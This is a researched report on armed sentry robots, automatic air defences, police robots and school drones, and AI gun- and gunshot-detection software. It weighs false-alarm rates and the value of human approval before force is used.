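Israel also tried armed patrol vehicles. One of the first, the AvantGuard of 2006, was meant to let two operators run a dozen or more vehicles at once. According to StrategyPage's *Robots Stand Guard* (2014), it was good enough for industrial parks, but too many things could go wrong in the desert along the Gaza border.

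Russia announced in March 2014 that robots would start helping to guard five ballistic missile bases that year, according to StrategyPage's *Russia Unleashes Armed Robots* (2014). By August the date had moved to 2020. The Moscow Times' *Battle Robots to Guard Russian Missile Silos by 2020* (2014) quotes the Defence Ministry's spokesman, who called the robot a "remote-controlled firing system". He expected tests to end in 2014, but in January 2015 the ministry was still preparing for tests, The Moscow Times reported. A stationary version, also remotely guided, passed military trials at a missile base south of Moscow, according to Army Recognition's *Russian Strategic Missile Force has tested new armed silo robot* (2016). There appears to be no independent confirmation that the robots ever went on regular duty.

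American patrol robots have been in use longer and are unarmed. The MDARS, a four-wheeled vehicle, began guarding military sites in 2004 and later patrolled a nuclear storage site in Nevada and a Marine Corps base in California. It drives its rounds on its own and can tell coyotes and deer from people. According to SIPRI, it also gives each intrusion a "threat score". When it finds an intruder, it alerts a human controller, who checks the video and takes action. StrategyPage thought the robot would be easy to arm and attributed its lack of weapons to possible legal, media and political problems.

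In July 2026 the maker of the Bullfrog, a machine gun with cameras and AI software, announced that the US Marine Corps had chosen the gun for its air defences (Sampson (2026), in *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*). The Marines want it to shoot down drones, but TechSpot's *The Marines' new AI gun can track and target people* points out that company footage also shows it switching to targets on the ground. The company confirms that the gun can identify and target people, and says that software protections stop it from engaging them without human oversight. The maker or a later customer could reverse the choice to include these protections, as with the Super aEgis II.

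In Ukraine, armed ground robots have moved from guarding positions to hunting the small Russian teams that slip through the lines. The Buria gun turret was first used in fixed, hidden positions and is now also mounted on vehicles. News Anyway's *Ukraine Ground Robots Get Weapons Turrets to Hunt Russian Infiltration Teams* (2026) says the vehicles drive autonomously, but it also quotes the manufacturer's representative describing two operators driving each one from 20 to 50 kilometres away.

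No government appears to have acknowledged a ground robot that guards a border or a base and fires on people by itself, though secret ones may exist. In *AI warfare is here* (2026), a US Army officer at an exercise in Morocco in May 2026 told CBS News that systems able to fire without a human in the loop already exist, but he would not say whether anyone had used them in a real operation.

### What South Korea is planning now

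South Korea has a stronger reason than most countries to replace guards with machines, because its number of young men is falling. Its active forces shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to about 450,000 in mid-2025. In April 2026 the defence minister said he wanted to cut the troops at frontline guard posts from about 22,000 to 6,000, with AI surveillance making up part of the difference (Yun (2026), in *South Korea plans major cut to frontline troops*). Critics doubted that technology could fully replace the soldiers, and the minister soon explained that 6,000 was a target for about 2040.

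South Korea's border plan is mostly for surveillance. Cameras, radars and drones will detect movement, classify it and warn an operator, while people will still make the important decisions, according to *Usuwają tysiące żołnierzy z granicy. Ich miejsce zajmą maszyny* (2026), a Polish report from Spider's Web. The report also lists likely faults, such as mistaking animals for people and performing poorly in rain and fog. The army aims to finish upgrading the border sensors by 2028 and to have an AI system for managing border operations by 2033, according to UA.News' *South Korea plans to create border guard brigades*.

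In October 2026 South Korea's army chief, General Kim Kyu-ha, called for robots and drones to take over dangerous missions inside the DMZ, after a North Korean mine had injured three soldiers there. He and the American commander in Korea agreed that the machines would need thorough testing first. Kim worried that a robot might stray across the line between the two Koreas and set off an incident, according to The Korea Times' *Army chief proposes deploying robots in DMZ in talks with Brunson* (2026). The public discussion was about scouting and searching, so South Korea, which built two robot guns twenty years earlier, is now planning to use robots mainly to observe.

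### How Phalanx and Patriot choose their targets

Some ships have guns that fire by themselves. Once a sailor switches the Phalanx gun to automatic mode, it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and shoots at targets, then checks whether it has destroyed them, unless the sailor stops it.

According to SIPRI, the gun's computer checks whether an object is coming closer, whether it will hit the ship if it stays on its path, and whether its speed is between two limits that the crew can adjust. If several objects meet these criteria, guns of this kind generally start with the most imminent threat.

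Ships leave the shot to the machine because missiles arrive so quickly. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds. If four arrive together, a sailor would hardly have time to read the screen before approving each shot.

The Patriot covers a much larger area and has a harder job, because it defends against aircraft as well as missiles. Its radar follows whatever is in the air, and its computer classifies each track largely by path and speed. It can also send a coded query. A reply proves that an aircraft is friendly, but an aircraft that doesn't reply may be an enemy, an airliner or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. Depending on how urgent the threat is, crews can require an operator to approve each launch or let the system fire by itself while they watch. In 2003, Patriots shot down a friendly aircraft in each mode.

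SIPRI counted at least 89 countries with automatic air defences, but found only three models of robotic sentry gun, one of them already retired. Designers seem to have been more careful on land. The naval Phalanx can fire at fast boats as well as missiles, while the land version fires only at projectiles in the air. SIPRI thinks this is mainly because the risk of hitting the wrong target is higher on land.

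### Why a missile is easier to judge than a person

The Phalanx doesn't need to identify who sent an object or why. Anything that flies at a ship as fast as a missile will do terrible damage if it hits, so the gun needs to measure little more than the object's path and speed. Few harmless things fly that way, and those that might, such as friendly aircraft, can be told to stay out of the area. Unlike a robot that guards against people, the Phalanx also doesn't have to recognize when a target is surrendering or lost.

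A person walking towards a fence is dangerous only if he intends harm or is about to cause it by accident, and a camera can't measure either. SIPRI found in 2017 that the best software could recognise walking, running and waving but couldn't tell why someone was running. Software has since become far better at interpreting pictures, and a modern system may well spot a rifle or a uniform. DODAAM was reportedly working on an update that would use uniforms to tell friend from foe.

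A uniform doesn't show whether a soldier means to attack or defect, though. A North Korean commando and a North Korean soldier who wants to defect may cross the same fence at the same hour in the same clothes, both carrying rifles. Even a perfect camera would record much the same thing until one of them spoke or fired. A human guard can't tell them apart by sight either, but he can call out, wait for an answer and judge whether it makes sense. A machine might learn to do this too, but it would need time, and advocates of automatic fire argue that it wouldn't have enough.

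The Patriot's job falls between the Phalanx's and a gate guard's. It can sensibly rely on path and speed when it faces a ballistic missile, but an aircraft may have a friendly pilot returning to base. Guarding a gate is even less like the Phalanx's job, so the Phalanx is poor evidence that a robot could do it.

### Do guards really stop paying attention?

The first practical argument for robot guards is that human guards get bored. A Samsung spokesman, quoted by Stilwell, said of the border guards his company's gun might replace that "human soldiers can easily fall asleep". Hilliker makes the same point about long watches over a place where nothing moves. Psychologists have figures on this, though neither the spokesman nor Hilliker gives any.

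In the 1940s Norman Mackworth studied the problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. He had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the rare jumps that were twice as long as usual. They missed about 15% of these in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. The decline largely disappeared when people watched for half an hour and then rested for half an hour.

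Rare targets are also harder to find, even in a short search, and a guard may see one real intruder in a career. In an experiment published in 2005, the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

These were volunteers in laboratories, with no officer supervising them and no enemy to face, but the record of the Korean border is consistent with the results. In February 2021 a North Korean man swam around the eastern end of the border and walked south. South Korea's military found that its cameras had picked him up ten times and that its guards had missed him the first eight. Alarms went off twice, but the soldier on watch thought they were malfunctioning.

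This is good evidence that people are poor at watching screens for hours. It supports using machines to watch, and perhaps shorter shifts, but gives much less support to letting machines shoot. In the 2021 case the equipment raised an alarm, but a soldier who was used to false alarms ignored it. A gun that had acted on the alarm by itself would have shot a man who had come to defect. Fewer false alarms would make soldiers less likely to ignore real ones, and South Korea announced in 2024 that it would install AI cameras partly for this reason (KBS World's *Seúl refuerza frontera intercoreana mediante IA*).

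### Danger and time

Robots also keep guards out of danger, which is a strong argument for using them. Hilliker retells a story about a Navy chief who was relieved to be writing to a robot company in Boston rather than to a dead sailor's family in Iowa. But a remote-controlled gun protects the guard just as well as an automatic one, so this benefit doesn't depend on letting the machine decide when to fire.

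Velez-Green's best argument for letting the gun decide when to fire is that there may be no time to ask an operator. A sniper may escape while an operator approves the shot, and a mass attack may require more decisions than the operators can make. Suppose one operator runs ten guns, each decision takes 20 seconds, and ten men rush the fence at once in different places. The operator makes the last decision after 200 seconds, by which time a man running at five metres per second has covered a kilometre.

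Velez-Green adds that a faster defence would make North Korea less likely to attack. That may be true, but a deterrent works only if the other side believes in it, and Samsung publicly denied that its gun could fire without human approval. He also accepts that a gun with human approval would be a large improvement over soldiers alone. His case for automatic fire therefore depends on the threat of a large, sudden attack, while in peacetime a guard mostly meets animals and occasionally a lost or desperate person.

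There is also some tension between sparing guards danger and saving time. A soldier who sees a figure with a rifle may have to shoot quickly to save his own life. Hilliker points out that a robot can hold its fire, even while someone is shooting at it, until there is no doubt about the target. If only a machine is at risk, there is usually time to ask a person before firing. Speed matters again when the robot is protecting people, such as those asleep in a barracks behind the fence.

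### Who walks into a closed zone

Defenders of automatic fire can answer much of this criticism by restricting such fire to places where nobody innocent should be. Velez-Green argues that the DMZ is such a place because it is so heavily fortified that anyone who gets within range can reasonably be presumed a combatant. Military Periscope's *SGR-1 sentry robot* likewise describes a gun that treats anyone entering the zone as an enemy. But Velez-Green says such a gun would do more harm than good on the US-Mexico border.

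Few places are as empty as the DMZ, but some people live there and others cross it. A South Korean farming village has stood inside it since the armistice. In 2009 a South Korean criminal on the run crossed the zone to seek asylum in the North, according to StrategyPage (2010). In October 2012 a North Korean soldier climbed the fences and reached the South Korean posts unnoticed. He knocked on the door of a barracks to give himself up, got no answer, and tried another. The incident embarrassed the army, and people cite it as proof that human guards fail, but an automatic gun that detected him might well have killed him.

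Soldiers from the garrison also enter the guarded area. On 21 September 2026, mines hurt three who were clearing a route for an inspection near the border line. Two were seriously injured, and others presumably had to go in to fetch them. Military Periscope reports that the SGR-A1 asks intruders for an access code. A healthy soldier who remembers the code can give it, but one who has just stepped on a mine may not be able to.

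Surrender causes a similar problem. Software that looks for raised arms will miss people who don't raise both, perhaps because they don't know the gesture, have an injured arm, are carrying a child, or are deaf, drunk or terrified. A human guard may get these cases wrong too, especially at night and under fire. But he might notice that something doesn't fit, which a gun programmed to treat everyone in the zone as an enemy can't do.

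Velez-Green proposes handling such mistakes with a switch that lets an operator shut the gun down. He acknowledges that this would probably come too late for the first victims and would mainly prevent further deaths. On a quiet border, the first victim is likely to be alone, so there may be no further deaths to prevent.

### What the safeguards cost in time

Most of the remedies increase certainty but take time, and how much the delay matters depends on how far away the gun first detects someone. The SGR-A1 could reportedly hit a person at 800 metres. A man running towards it at five metres per second would need 160 seconds to cover that distance. He would run 150 metres if given a warning and half a minute to respond, and another 150 if an operator then took half a minute to look at the picture, which would leave him 500 metres away. In fog or woodland, where the gun may not detect him until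 he is 100 metres away, he would reach it in 20 seconds, before the warning period was over.

Clear ground and good sensors therefore leave time for a human to approve each shot. Automatic fire would be least likely to hit an innocent person in the closed zones that defenders have in mind, with their cleared strips and long views. But it is also less necessary there, because these are often the places where fire could most easily be held until a human approves it.

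A mistake does less harm when the weapon is non-lethal. In 2022 the Israeli army put a remote-controlled launcher at a checkpoint in Hebron, in the West Bank, and said it would fire stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets. Best Practice AI, a weak source on weapons, lists rubber bullets among the SGR-A1's options. Such rounds can still maim or kill, and they work only at fairly short range, so the gun can't use them until people come closer. A determined attacker may get closer still while the gun is firing them.

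Another weakness of human approval is that it needs a working communications link. StrategyPage warned in 2014 that an enemy that got close enough could destroy the remotely controlled guns and their sensors, leaving the operators blind. Hamas did this on the Gaza border on 7 October 2023, using drones to drop explosives on guns, cameras and communications masts before its fighters broke through the fence.

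This is probably the best argument for guns that can keep firing without an operator, though a gun with no working camera can't aim, whether a person or software decides to fire. The designer has to choose in advance what a gun will do when it loses contact with its operator. Israel's Trophy, which shoots down rockets fired at vehicles, reportedly shuts off if it is on an unmanned vehicle and the link fails. A border gun built that way would have been useless on 7 October, while one that switched to automatic would have been firing unsupervised as Israeli soldiers and civilians fled near the same fence.

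## Robots and the police response to shootings

When a gunman attacks people in a public place in the United States, the shooting is usually over before the police can stop it. Blair and Schweit (2014), in *A Study of Active Shooter Incidents in the United States*, examined 160 such attacks between 2000 and 2013 for the FBI, leaving out gang and drug violence. Of the 63 attacks whose length they could establish, 44 ended within five minutes, including 23 within two. In at least 107 of the 160, the shooting ended before officers arrived and could confront the gunman.

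Campus Safety, a trade magazine, gives a median police response time of three minutes for 2000 to 2012. Many attacks are over in less time than that, but a robot kept in the building might reach the gunman in seconds.

Officers who do arrive in time run a serious risk. According to HuffPost, they confronted the gunman in 45 of the attacks, and at least one officer died or was injured in 21 of those. ABC13's *Active-Shooter Cases Spike at a 'Troubling' Rate* reports a total of nine officers killed and 28 wounded. In the FBI's *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States, 2024* (2025), six of the 24 attacks in 2024 led to an exchange of fire with police, which killed one officer and wounded five.

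Danger can also make officers wait. On 24 May 2022 an 18-year-old with a rifle killed 19 children and two teachers at Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. The gunman died 77 minutes after the first officers arrived, according to American School & University's *Uvalde Review* (2024). Attorney General Merrick Garland said that 33 pupils and three teachers, many of them wounded, were trapped with the gunman for most of that time (quoted by Good Morning America). Garland also said that lives would have been saved if the police had gone straight after the gunman (quoted in full by Education Week, 2024).

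The practical case for robots is that a robot can go through a classroom door without anyone risking their life, and one already in the building can do so before the police arrive.

Responding faster and protecting officers require different robots, though. A robot that the police bring with them can spare officers danger, but it arrives no sooner than they do, so it can't shorten a two-minute attack. Uvalde is also a weaker example than it seems. A robot would have helped the first officers to approach the classrooms, who came under fire and fell back. But commanders would have had to order it in, and the Justice Department's reviewers criticised them above all for treating the gunman as a barricaded suspect, who could be waited out, when he was still a threat to the children around him.

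In 90 of the 160 attacks, the gunman ended the shooting himself by stopping, fleeing or committing suicide. A faster response could still have saved some victims, but nobody knows how many. Campus Safety's *FBI: Active Shooter Incidents Down 50% in 2024* reports that police responded to that year's four school attacks in an average of one minute 48 seconds, and that the attacks lasted three minutes 18 seconds on average. These figures are even less help because there were so few attacks, and in three of them the gunman killed himself before the police arrived.

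### Dallas, 2016

On the night of 7 July 2016 Micah Johnson, a 25-year-old Army reservist, opened fire on police officers at a protest in Dallas, killing five. Counts of the wounded officers range from seven, in James (2016), *An Apparent First in U.S. Law Enforcement Use of Unmanned Ground Vehicles*, a note for Congress, to nine, in DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016).

Johnson shot his way into a community college and took cover at the end of a hallway lined with offices and computer servers. He was bleeding, but he held off the police for more than four hours, the Dallas Observer reports. He exchanged fire with officers and spoke to a negotiator by telephone. He said he wanted to kill more officers and that the police would eventually find explosives.

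The police chief, David Brown, told his tactical team to find a way to stop Johnson without endangering more officers. They chose their bomb disposal robot, a remote-controlled vehicle with a camera and a mechanical arm. An operator drove it up to a wall beside Johnson's position, where it left an explosive charge. The police detonated the charge and killed him. As far as anyone knew, American police had never before killed a suspect with a robot.

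People made every decision in this attack, including the target, the method and the timing, and the robot carried the explosive. By then the police could hardly have been wrong about who Johnson was, because he had been shooting at them and talking to them for hours.

Earlier that night, the police had published a photograph of Mark Hughes and called him a suspect, though he had nothing to do with the shooting. Hughes was one of 20 to 30 people who, according to officials, carried rifles at the march, which is legal in Texas. He handed his rifle to an officer, and the police later released him. A machine programmed to look for a man with a rifle would have found Hughes and a couple of dozen others before it found Johnson.

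James collected opinions about the killing. Its defenders said that a situation that justifies lethal force justifies almost any form of it, and that the bomb was no different in principle from a sniper's rifle. Critics worried that force becomes easier to use when the officer is far away and safe, so police may kill a suspect they could have waited out. Brown replied that Johnson had "already killed us in a grave way".

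The critics' worry is reasonable, but the public evidence doesn't settle whether it applies to Dallas. Johnson was wounded and cornered, which suggests the police could have waited longer, but he was also armed and threatening to use explosives. A grand jury declined to charge the officers in January 2018, and prosecutors told reporters that a grand jury examines every police shooting there (CBS News' *Officers Who Killed Dallas Police Ambush Sniper Will Not Face Charges*). The authorities withheld the ballistic reports and the transcripts of the negotiations, according to KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018). The transcripts would show whether Johnson ever came close to surrendering.

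The Dallas case supports the argument that robots can keep officers out of danger, since no officer had to walk down that hallway. It provides no evidence about how quickly robots can respond to a shooting, because police sent the robot in more than four hours after Johnson took cover.

### San Francisco and Axon

California requires police forces to get local politicians' approval for military-style equipment. When San Francisco's police listed their robots in 2022, they asked for permission to kill with them in extreme cases. On 29 November the city's Board of Supervisors agreed by eight votes to three. The policy let police use robots to kill only if lives were in imminent danger and other options would not work, and only a few senior officers could give the order. The police said they had no plans to put guns on robots but might send one in with explosives, as Dallas police had done.

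Protests followed, and a week later the supervisors reversed themselves. They banned lethal use for the time being and sent the question back to a committee. The police never armed a robot under the policy.

Six months before that vote, Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had proposed something closer to a robot guard: drones that would carry Tasers and wait inside schools. It announced the plan nine days after the Uvalde shooting. Human operators would fly the drones, and Axon hoped to incapacitate a gunman in under 60 seconds.

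Weeks before the announcement, Axon's ethics board of outside experts had voted eight to four against a much smaller trial of Taser drones with police. Nine of the twelve members resigned over the announcement, objecting that Axon had gone ahead without them, that the plan would require constant camera surveillance of schools, and that the drones had no realistic chance of solving the problem. Autonomy was not their main objection, since the plan left the decision to fire with a person. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, paused the project.

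### Drones that answer emergency calls

In 2018 police in Chula Vista, California, began sending camera drones from rooftops to emergency calls. Many other American police departments have since done the same. The drones, which are unarmed, often arrive before any officer and show the police what is happening.

Police in Chula Vista say a caller reported a man waving a gun outside a taco shop. A drone's camera showed that the "gun" was a lighter when the man lit a cigarette with it, so the officers on their way could relax.

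The anecdote comes from the programme's supporters, but the benefit is easy to believe. A person who was in no danger and under little time pressure used a good camera to correct another person's mistake. An armed drone that acted on the caller's description would not have used what the camera showed next.

### School drones with pilots in Texas

Campus Guardian Angel, a company in Austin, Texas, has revived Axon's idea. It keeps small drones in armoured boxes in school corridors. *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) reports that Florida and Georgia each set aside about $550,000 for trials in a total of eight schools across the two states. Deltona High School in Florida, which has 1,700 pupils, was to get 39 drones. *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (Roebuck, 2026) reports that the school had installed them by October 2026.

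When a teacher presses a panic button, pilots in Austin take over the drones. One colleague tries to find the gunman and follow him, another picks the most useful views from the school's cameras, and others talk to teachers and police. Justin Marston, the company's founder, explained in Straight Arrow News' *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* that a commander, usually someone with hostage-rescue experience, directs the team. The pilots can distract a gunman with sirens and strobe lights, spray him with pepper gel or fly a drone into him. In WSB-TV's *Georgia schools testing drones that can respond to emergencies faster than police*, Marston argued that drones can take risks that nobody would ask a person to take.

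Marston wants his team to respond within five seconds, reach the gunman within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. Forty of the 63 attacks that Blair and Schweit could time lasted longer than two minutes, so a team that met those targets would often arrive during the attack. Some attacks would still be too short for the team to stop. In January 2025 a pupil at Antioch High School in Nashville fired ten shots in 17 seconds and then killed himself. If someone had pressed a button at the first shot, a drone that took 15 seconds to arrive would have reached him two seconds before the shooting ended.

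Nobody has used these drones in a real shooting. Hartman (2026), in *Photos: Texas company pitches drone response to school shootings*, describes a drill in a Texas school during the winter holidays, with actors playing the injured and police officers in place of pupils. A drill in an empty school, like a missile test on a range cleared of other ships, can show whether the drone can get there and knock somebody down, but not how well a pilot picks out one boy in a corridor full of running teenagers.

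Michael Dorn, a school safety consultant, told Blad that the scheme rests on wrong assumptions about how attacks unfold. He would first ask whether a school had done everything that is more likely to prevent deaths. The company charges about $8 per pupil a month, or about $163,000 a year at a school the size of Deltona. Dorn's question is a good one, but it doesn't show that the drones would fail.

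None of the machines described so far used force autonomously, and none of their promoters proposed that they should.

| Case | Force | Who decides to use it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas police robot, 2016 | Explosive | Police chief and tactical team | Killed one man |
| San Francisco policy, 2022 | Explosive | A few senior officers | City reversed it within about a week |
| Axon school drone, 2022 | Taser | Remote operator | Axon paused it |
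| Emergency-call drones, since 2018 | None | Nobody | In wide use |
| Campus Guardian Angel, 2025–26 | Pepper gel, ramming | Remote pilot | Trials; no real shooting yet |

Police have used only remote-controlled robots against gunmen, so people who want a robot to stop a gunman by itself have no police precedent to cite.

### One attacker among many armed people

Holding a gun does not reliably identify the attacker in a shooting, because other people may be armed too. In seven of Blair and Schweit's 160 cases, off-duty officers or armed civilians, including security guards, exchanged fire with the attacker and helped to end the shooting. A robot that fired on anyone holding a gun would not have distinguished them from the attacker. Unarmed people restrained the attacker in 21 other cases, and such a robot could also shoot anyone who took the attacker's gun while doing so.

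Human officers have killed armed bystanders they mistook for the attacker. In June 2021 a man in Arvada, Colorado, killed a policeman, and a passer-by named Johnny Hurley shot the attacker with his own pistol. Hurley then picked up the attacker's rifle. An officer who had just come outside saw a man with a rifle and killed him. On Thanksgiving night in 2018, police answering gunfire in a shopping mall in Hoover, Alabama, killed Emantic Bradford, who was carrying a pistol, and at first wrongly announced that they had shot the gunman.

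These deaths suggest that a person on the scene can't be relied on to know who the attacker is. (The next section covers experiments on how often people make such errors.) A robot doesn't need to fire to save itself, so it could wait for the man with the rifle to put the weapon down. But if he is the attacker, people may die while the robot waits.

The number of armed people also grows as help arrives. Nearly 400 officers from about two dozen agencies eventually came to Uvalde, some in uniform and others in ordinary clothes. There was one attacker, so software that recognised every gun perfectly and treated each person carrying one as the attacker would have been right about roughly one person in 400.

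Police could give officers a radio tag that signals a robot to leave them alone. The tag would help only the officers wearing one, not an off-duty policeman who had run in from the car park, or Hurley. Military aircraft carry a similar device, and in 2003 a Patriot crew shot down a British Tornado whose device had failed.

An attacker can also blend in with the people fleeing. In 2018 the gunman at a high school in Parkland, Florida, dropped his rifle and walked out among the students. Officers were following his movements on the school's security video, which they thought was live but was delayed by more than 20 minutes. A robot using the same feed would have searched an area he had already left.

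An error by the pilots in Austin would usually do less harm than the one in Arvada did. A pupil hit with pepper gel will probably recover. But even a drone with no lethal weapon could get people killed if it blinded a policeman or rammed a teacher holding the attacker down. Kenneth Trump, who runs a school security firm, told Straight Arrow News that there were "so many variables, and a high risk of unintended consequences".

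### What gun and gunshot detectors get wrong

Hundreds of American schools already use software to look for guns. Omnilert, a company in Virginia, sells a system that searches images from a school's existing cameras for people and nearby objects. If an object looks enough like a gun, the company's staff review the image and may send it to the school, whose staff decide whether to call the police.

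On the evening of 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, was sitting outside with friends after football practice and had been eating crisps. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives the times. Omnilert issued an alert at 7.04. By 7.06 school safety staff and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it. At 7.17 the principal, who hadn't noticed the cancellation, reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local station. The first officer arrived at 7.23.

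Allen had a crisp packet. He told reporters that about eight police cars came and that officers pointed guns at him, made him kneel and handcuffed him (WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*).

Maryland's inspector general for education found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with something sticking out slightly beyond his fingers, rather than to the packet alone, the Baltimore Banner reports. Four pupils have since sued the company, the county, school officials and police officers. They allege that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to Matthews (2026) in *What is Omnilalert?*. Omnilert called the alert a "false positive" but said the system had worked as designed, the Baltimore Sun (2025) reported. Both statements can be true, because the designers expected people to check the software's alerts.

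The inspector general found no racial bias, reasoning that the software looks at objects and takes no account of race. But software that is never told anyone's race can still make more mistakes about dark-skinned people, for example in poor light, and only a comparison of error rates would show whether this software does. Allen's grandfather also questioned the human response, asking whether the principal would have called the police about white pupils.

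The Kenwood alert was one of thousands. The investigators found that Omnilert's reviewers had dismissed 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts that reached the school district over two years required a call to the police. Together, these figures mean that fewer than one flag in 2,500 led to a justified call. Matthews points out that this isn't quite a false-alarm rate, since some of the other flags were for replica guns or objects worth checking.

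Omnilert's software was also running in Nashville when the pupil at Antioch High School killed a 16-year-old girl, but it raised no alarm before the shots. The company told reporters for Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026) that he had not brandished the gun in view of a camera running the software. Better recognition would therefore not have helped. A wounded pupil's lawsuit argues that the company failed to make clear enough that the software had such limits.

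Other makers' detectors have also made mistakes. One mistook a clarinet for a gun. A pupil in Utica, New York, carried a hunting knife through scanners made by Evolv and stabbed a classmate. Evolv later settled a federal complaint about its advertising.

The detectors do find real weapons. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose system identified six real firearms. ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, told Undark that it had found more than 1,000 guns, real and fake, but didn't say how many were real. Beidi Dong, a criminologist, said the software does well in scientific tests but that nobody yet knows how well it works in real schools. Finding out would require counting the guns it missed, which is difficult because a gun that stays in a backpack all day leaves no record.

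Gunshot detectors have a longer history. ShotSpotter, the best known, uses microphones on roofs and lamp posts to locate loud bangs, and its staff check the recordings before they alert the police. Chicago's inspector general reviewed about 50,000 alerts from 2020 and early 2021 and found that officers had recorded evidence of a gun crime in about 9% of them. New York City's comptroller reviewed 940 alerts from June 2023, of which police confirmed 13% as shootings. Some of the rest were also real, because a gunman can fire, miss and drive off before anyone comes, but a robot sent to every alert would mostly meet people who had done nothing.

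In January 2024, Chicago police officers responded to a ShotSpotter alert and heard a bang. One of them fired at a youth who had been setting off fireworks, but missed.

### Five million sightings a day

Gun-detection software on school cameras has the same base-rate problem as a guarded gate, but it checks far more harmless things. Suppose a large school district's cameras give the software five million sightings a day, each being one look at one object, and the software wrongly reports a gun only once in a million sightings. These figures are invented, but the error rate is set low, in the software's favor.

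The district will then get five false alarms a day, or 900 in a 180-day school year. If one pupil a year brings a gun into view and the software detects it 90% of the time, the district can expect 0.9 true alerts a year, so about one alert in 1,000 will be true.

Making the software better at spotting guns hardly changes this. Even with perfect detection, only one alert in 901 would be true. Cutting false alarms to one in ten million would do more, leaving 90 a year, but a robot that acted on every alert would still confront about 100 harmless people for each armed one.

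Human reviewers can improve the odds enormously. Say a reviewer dismisses 99% of the false alarms and passes 95% of the real guns.

| Who must agree before anyone acts | False alerts a year | Real guns reported a year | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 900 | 0.90 | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Software and one reviewer | 9 | 0.86 | About 1 in 12 |
| Software and two reviewers who err independently | 0.09 | 0.81 | About 9 in 10 |
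| Software and two reviewers who make the same errors | 9 | 0.86 | About 1 in 12 |

Each reviewer also dismisses a few images that show real guns. A second reviewer who looks at the same blurred picture of a hand as the first adds little, and less than a teacher who walks over and sees that the person is holding a packet of crisps.

Once somebody has heard shots, there is almost certainly a gunman, and the difficulty is to find him. If software checks each of 1,700 pupils once, mistakes one harmless pupil in 1,000 for the attacker and recognises the real one 90% of the time, it will flag an average of 1.7 harmless pupils and 0.9 attackers. About a third of its alerts will be right, which is far better than one in 1,000 and good enough to tell a pilot where to look. But a machine that fired on each alert would on average shoot more innocent pupils than attackers, and this calculation leaves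 out armed officers.

### Where human review fails

Baltimore County's system let people act on an alert without every reviewer's agreement, which the table assumes can't happen. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, five from the schools and ten from the police. The district's safety staff corrected the error that Omnilert's reviewers had let through, as a second reviewer should, but the principal still passed the alert on.

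The inspector general's office partly blamed the design, because the cancellation came as a separate text message that a person enlarging the picture on a phone could easily overlook. It also found no attendance records for the training administrators were supposed to have had, and recommended that the district reconsider how many people get the alerts.

That recommendation matters because a wrong response is less likely when a reviewer can stop an alert, but more likely when any recipient can set off a response alone. If each of 15 recipients independently had a 1% chance of wrongly acting on a cancelled alert, the chance of at least one doing so would be about 14%.

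Reviewers also get used to false alarms. In the example above, someone who checks every alert sees about 1,000 harmless objects for each gun. The soldier on the Korean border who ignored two alarms in 2021 had also become used to frequent false alarms. In Nashville, there was no alert to review.

Time is the hardest limit for an armed robot, because people need time to review an alert and a school shooting may leave them almost none. The staff in Baltimore County took up to two minutes to cancel the alert, and a robot that waited that long would have been useless in Nashville, where the attack lasted 17 seconds. If a drone had launched on the Baltimore County alert without waiting for review and met the Austin company's target, it would have reached Allen in 15 seconds, a minute or so before the cancellation. The police took 19 minutes to arrive. They pointed their guns at him and searched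 him, but did not fire.

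## Experiments on machine recognition and human supervision

At Kenwood High School, software mistook a crisp packet for a gun. One group of reviewers let the error through and another caught it, but the police still came. A single case can't show how often software makes such mistakes or how often people catch them. Experiments can measure these rates better, because researchers know the right answers in advance and can repeat the same task hundreds of times.

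### Software that meets unfamiliar pictures

Engineers train recognition software by giving it thousands of labelled pictures, and it adjusts its settings until its answers match the labels. It will use anything that separates the groups, including the season, the camera angle or the ground behind the target. If most tanks in the pictures stand on snow and most lorries on tarmac, the software may partly learn to tell snow from tarmac. It could then misidentify a tank on a road.

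In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson of the US Air Force described a failed test of an experimental targeting program. The Defense One article *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well at first with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile, but its performance dropped sharply when testers changed the sensor and the viewing angle. Slashdot's *An Experimental Target-Recognition AI Mistakenly Thought It Was Succeeding* (2021) quotes Simpson as saying that the program was right 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

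For a supervisor, the program's false confidence is worse than its low accuracy. If the program raises 100 alerts under the changed conditions, each marked 90% certain, an operator who believes the figure will expect about 10 mistakes and get about 75. Allowing the machine to fire only when it is 90% confident wouldn't help, because the same faulty settings produce both the answer and the confidence.

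This was one experimental program, summarised by a general, and recognition software has improved greatly since. But engineers had known about the problem for decades. In 1988, Boone and Steinberg proposed measuring it by training a program on ships seen from one direction, then testing it from directions further and further away. The wider the range of angles over which the program stays about 90% accurate, the better it is. A navy can collect radar profiles of known warships from every side, but a guard robot's training data can't include every way a person might walk up to a gate.

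People can also make themselves look unfamiliar on purpose. In his book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes a DARPA test in which engineers spent six days training a detector on US Marines walking around. They then challenged eight Marines to reach it without being detected. Two somersaulted across the ground, two hid under a cardboard box and one dressed as a fir tree. All eight succeeded. This is only an anecdote, but it shows how a detector can learn to recognize people walking without learning to recognize people in general.

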